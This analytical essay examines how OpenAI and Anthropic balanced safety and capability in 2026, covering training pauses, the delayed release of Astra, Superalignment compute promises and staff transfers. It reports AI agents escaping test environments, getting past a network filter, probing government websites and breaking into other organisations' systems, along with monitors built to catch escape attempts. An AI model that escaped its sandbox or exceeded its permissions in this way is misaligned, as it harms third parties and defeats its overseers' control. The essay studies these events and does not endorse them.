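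OpenAI told reporters that its measures were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Heath (2026) described the escaped model as their starting point in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also told Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". These explanations are compatible, since people who have just seen one model misbehave are likely to pay more attention when others do.

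OpenAI has not disclosed who first proposed the pauses or whether anyone opposed them. Most of the public arguments for them came from the people who run the company and its research. Altman wrote that it was "a good time to slow down". Jason Wolfe, an employee, thanked the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for being thoughtful and vocal about safety in a public post that thezvi reproduces.

In September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that companies must scale up AI only as fast as their confidence in its safety allows, and that no lab could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer. He also wrote that OpenAI was focusing its research on AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Safety staff had gained an ally in charge of the research, but he remained committed to making the models more capable.

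### What the August restrictions cost

OpenAI says the pauses were expensive, but one of them slowed its research less than the drop in computing power for Astra-class models suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning on these models fell by 59.2 per cent in the week after 7 August. Researchers moved much of it to other models, whose use of computing power rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

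These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing power in the comparison. If the total was initially 100 units, Astra-class use fell from about 25.5 units to 10.4 and other models' use rose from about 74.5 to 87.3, so the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats this as a measure of what a restriction can achieve in a company that wants it to succeed. The restriction was not a complete failure, since it was meant to keep a dangerous model on secure systems, not to leave chips idle. The July shutdown had already caused a much sharper fall in training. But a safety team that wins a restriction on one model may speed up work on another.

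Astra's own delay was short. Altman had said that the slowdown would mainly affect later releases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model did have Critical hacking ability and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI began releasing Astra that week, less than four weeks after restricting work on it.

OpenAI supported the decision with a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra never did. This is evidence of improvement, but OpenAI designed, ran and reported the test itself.

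### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Within weeks, OpenAI's agents again reached the public internet when they were not supposed to. This was the first time it had happened since the company said it had taken preventive measures, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

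Reports differ on what prompted the pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had got past a network filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites in the summer. In both accounts, the company was responding to something its agents had already done.

Chen told MIT Technology Review that the known break-outs happened in one cluster of activity in May and June, under testing procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. That may explain the summer's disclosures, but not an escape in September.

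OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of safety staff's influence, because the model had not yet harmed any users and the company had been preparing to sell access to it. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told reporters that the company had "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users.

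RedState, a conservative news site that published Jain's statement, concluded that OpenAI had given up a product its own safety team would not clear. Jain explained the standard but not who applied it, and OpenAI's written rules leave the decision to the chief executive. He may have followed her advice or reached the same view himself. Launching a model that exceeded its instructions would also have been hard to defend, since news of the decision came just after OpenAI announced its latest training pause.

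Critics had expected the July move under research to leave safety staff unable to hold back a product. This case is some evidence against that prediction, though it is a single decision from an exceptional week. A model that stays inside the company can also still be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack had shown.

### Anthropic's pauses and its six-week delay

According to Axios, Anthropic said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. On 31 August it disclosed that it had stopped some work. The statements do not strictly contradict each other, because Anthropic had paused particular tests and training environments, not the development of a whole model, but few readers of the first would have guessed that any training had stopped.

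OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three other organisations. Anthropic then paused cyber evaluations by outside testers and, briefly, its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor to detect escape attempts. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes the company as saying it needed time to install the monitoring and better isolate its test systems.

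The same announcement disclosed an earlier decision to transfer about 150 product engineers. Gizmodo noted that the transfers began in early April, around the time Anthropic said it would not publicly release its Mythos model. The security team had warned that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic did not yet know of the three break-ins, so they cannot explain why the security team prevailed.

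The April effort still missed the most immediate danger. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' systems, where the break-ins happened. Security staff had enough authority to interrupt research, but they used it to protect the systems they were worried about.

Amodei announced a longer delay on 30 November. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. He said that no incident or particular concern had caused the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

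How much progress a six-week delay loses depends on how fast the company is moving. METR, which had recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that rate applied to all its work, Anthropic would lose about as much progress in a six-week delay now as it would have lost in a twelve-week delay in 2025. The real loss is probably smaller, because staff can keep improving existing models while the new one is delayed.

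CNN reported, in a story carried by Scripps News, that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. The same story says the company had continued to release models in recent months, and other press accounts mention only the training delay. The release pause may apply to a narrower group of models, or CNN may have misunderstood Amodei's essay.

Press accounts attribute the November decision to Amodei, the chief executive, and do not mention a recommendation from a safety team. Such a team may well have asked for the delay, since Amodei described detailed work on security and alignment that the company wanted to finish first. He did not say who would judge in January whether that work was good enough.

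### The computing power promised to Superalignment

Launch delays are temporary, and a company that values safety also has to give it people and computing power. The best-documented case is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

OpenAI's promise applied to the computing power it had secured when it made the promise, not to what it would buy later, and the wording did not make clear how the 20 per cent would be spread over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said that nobody had told the team how to calculate its share. It might mean 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent a year for three years with most of the rest in the last.

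About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything near the computing power it was promised. OpenAI set its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could request additional "flex" capacity between budget meetings. Executives routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals. Others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

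Five of the sources said the problems got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work, and without him the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share of computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. On either account, the public promise did little to help the team, which had to ask the same executives for computing power every quarter.

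A later investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share of computing power at 1 to 2 per cent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI could conceivably argue that this matched the slowest possible schedule, under which most of the computing power would come in the fourth year, but the team lasted less than a year.

### Comparing the figures for 2026

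The more recent figures are larger, but they measure different things. The table gives the base of each and whether outsiders have checked it.

| Figure | Base | Source | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for Superalignment, promised in 2023 | Computing power secured by July 2023, over four years | OpenAI | Kahn's sources say the team got far less; no audit is public |
| 1–2% for Superalignment | OpenAI's computing power; no precise base given | The New Yorker, summarised by daily.dev | Independent reporting, but no public audit |
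| 5–10% moved from training to safety, 2026 | OpenAI's computing resources; the previous safety share is not public | Chen, through Newsroom America | None reported |
| About 20% for monitoring, 2026 | Only the computing used to run the models under watch | OpenAI | None reported |
| About 150 engineers, spring 2026 | Product engineers; no total given | Anthropic | None reported |
| "Dozens" of staff, then more than 100 others, late 2026 | Mainly technical staff; no total given | Amodei, through Mathur | None reported |

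Chen's figure of 5 to 10 per cent covers only the computing power that OpenAI transferred to safety, not safety's total share. That share might have risen from 2 to 7 per cent or from 15 to 25 per cent. It is also unclear how long the transfer will last. If OpenAI returns the computing power to training once it has rebuilt its safeguards, the figure will apply to only a few months.

Altman said the company had moved computing power to new monitoring systems as well as alignment research. Monitoring alone could take up most of it. If the monitored models used 30 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, and monitoring them required an additional 20 per cent of that amount, monitoring would use 6 per cent of the company's total. This would make the company safer but give alignment researchers no more capacity for experiments, so the figure cannot be compared directly with the promise to Superalignment.

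The two groups of Anthropic staff also did different work. The product engineers who moved in April went to security, reliability and privacy, while some researchers moved from training to safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria for returning. The "dozens" Amodei mentioned in November came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and went to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were now following them.

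Moving the leaders of capability work is probably a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than moving the same number of junior engineers. Engineers may also listen more readily to a colleague who recently led a training team. But a transfer increases the amount of safety work without changing who decides on a launch. Neither announcement said whether the safety teams would keep the new staff, or who would set their pay in the meantime.

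Reported testing times are even harder to compare, because some cover one person's access to a model and others cover a particular set of tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that one GPT-4 tester had six months, while some testers of OpenAI's later o3 model had less than a week. GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests took a week in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's launch was delayed almost a week for additional tests in 2025. OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations faster, which is plausible, but a shorter period is more worrying when testers are looking for dangers that nobody has written a test for yet.

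Outsiders have good reason to want these figures checked. The Australian government said OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national healthcare system, according to Newsroom America. Fortune (2026) reported that another group of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. Neither case shows that the resource figures are wrong, but if outsiders can learn of break-ins late or by accident, they are unlikely to notice if a company quietly moves computing power back to training. METR's review at Anthropic shows that an outside group can examine internal data, and the same access could be used to check a pledge of staff or computing power.

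### Why safety gained weight in 2026

Fear after incidents best explains OpenAI's timing. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had started a broader change in how the labs thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Most of OpenAI's halts followed something its agents had already done, and only months earlier the company had been directing more resources to ChatGPT.

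The fear may have been for OpenAI itself rather than for the public. Joshua Saxe, whose post thezvi quotes, described OpenAI as "a rational microeconomic actor" protecting itself. A company does not want models that hack its own systems and expose it to lawsuits. thezvi accepts much of this but adds that OpenAI had previously been less careful than even its own interests required. Self-interest had not been enough to make the company monitor its test agents properly before July.

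Greater authority for safety teams explains less at OpenAI. The company had put its safety teams under research shortly before the attack. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* pointed out that the disputed end of the Preparedness team came just after the attack. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI gave safety staff any new right to stop a release. Their advice seems to have had more influence because leaders were worried. The restrictions on Astra are a partial exception, since evaluators could rely on a written threshold that the company had set before any of its models came close to reaching it.

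Authority better explains Anthropic's effort in April, when its security team redirected other people's work before the company knew of the break-ins. Even then, the team needed leaders' support, and Mythos's ability to help attackers, which had kept it from public release, made the team's warnings easier to believe.

Coming regulation may have encouraged the later decisions. Grande (2026) reported that on 30 November both chief executives called for stricter rules and cited their companies' voluntary pauses. A company that has paused can more credibly ask lawmakers to restrict everyone, and it has a reason to want the rules before its rivals pull ahead. These motives are consistent with Amodei's delay, which he announced in the same essay as his proposals for legislation, but they don't explain the July shutdown well, because OpenAI was then trying to contain a problem in its own systems.

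In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win rules that would favour the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. This is a journalist's judgement of their character and cannot settle the question. Even a sincere executive can benefit from looking careful.

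Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its six-week delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. This is some evidence that caution need not hurt a company, but it is hard to identify the cause of a single day's rise. The shares had fallen a long way since their first day, and investors may have been reacting to other news. Amodei himself described the company's delays as costly.

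The wish to appear careful is a more plausible motive for how Anthropic and OpenAI described these measures than for the measures themselves. A company that wanted only to appear careful would have chosen measures that people could see. Anthropic froze its training environments in April but published a detailed account only at the end of August, after the break-ins had become public. OpenAI's restrictions on code and network access disrupted research in ways that customers would not notice.

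Competition for staff gives companies a commercial reason to be cautious. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, safety-minded researchers have some influence even without a veto, as long as rivals want to hire them and leaders believe they might leave. Freedman also said that the companies' efforts will last for a time that depends on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside the company. By early December, neither company had gone long enough without an incident to test that.
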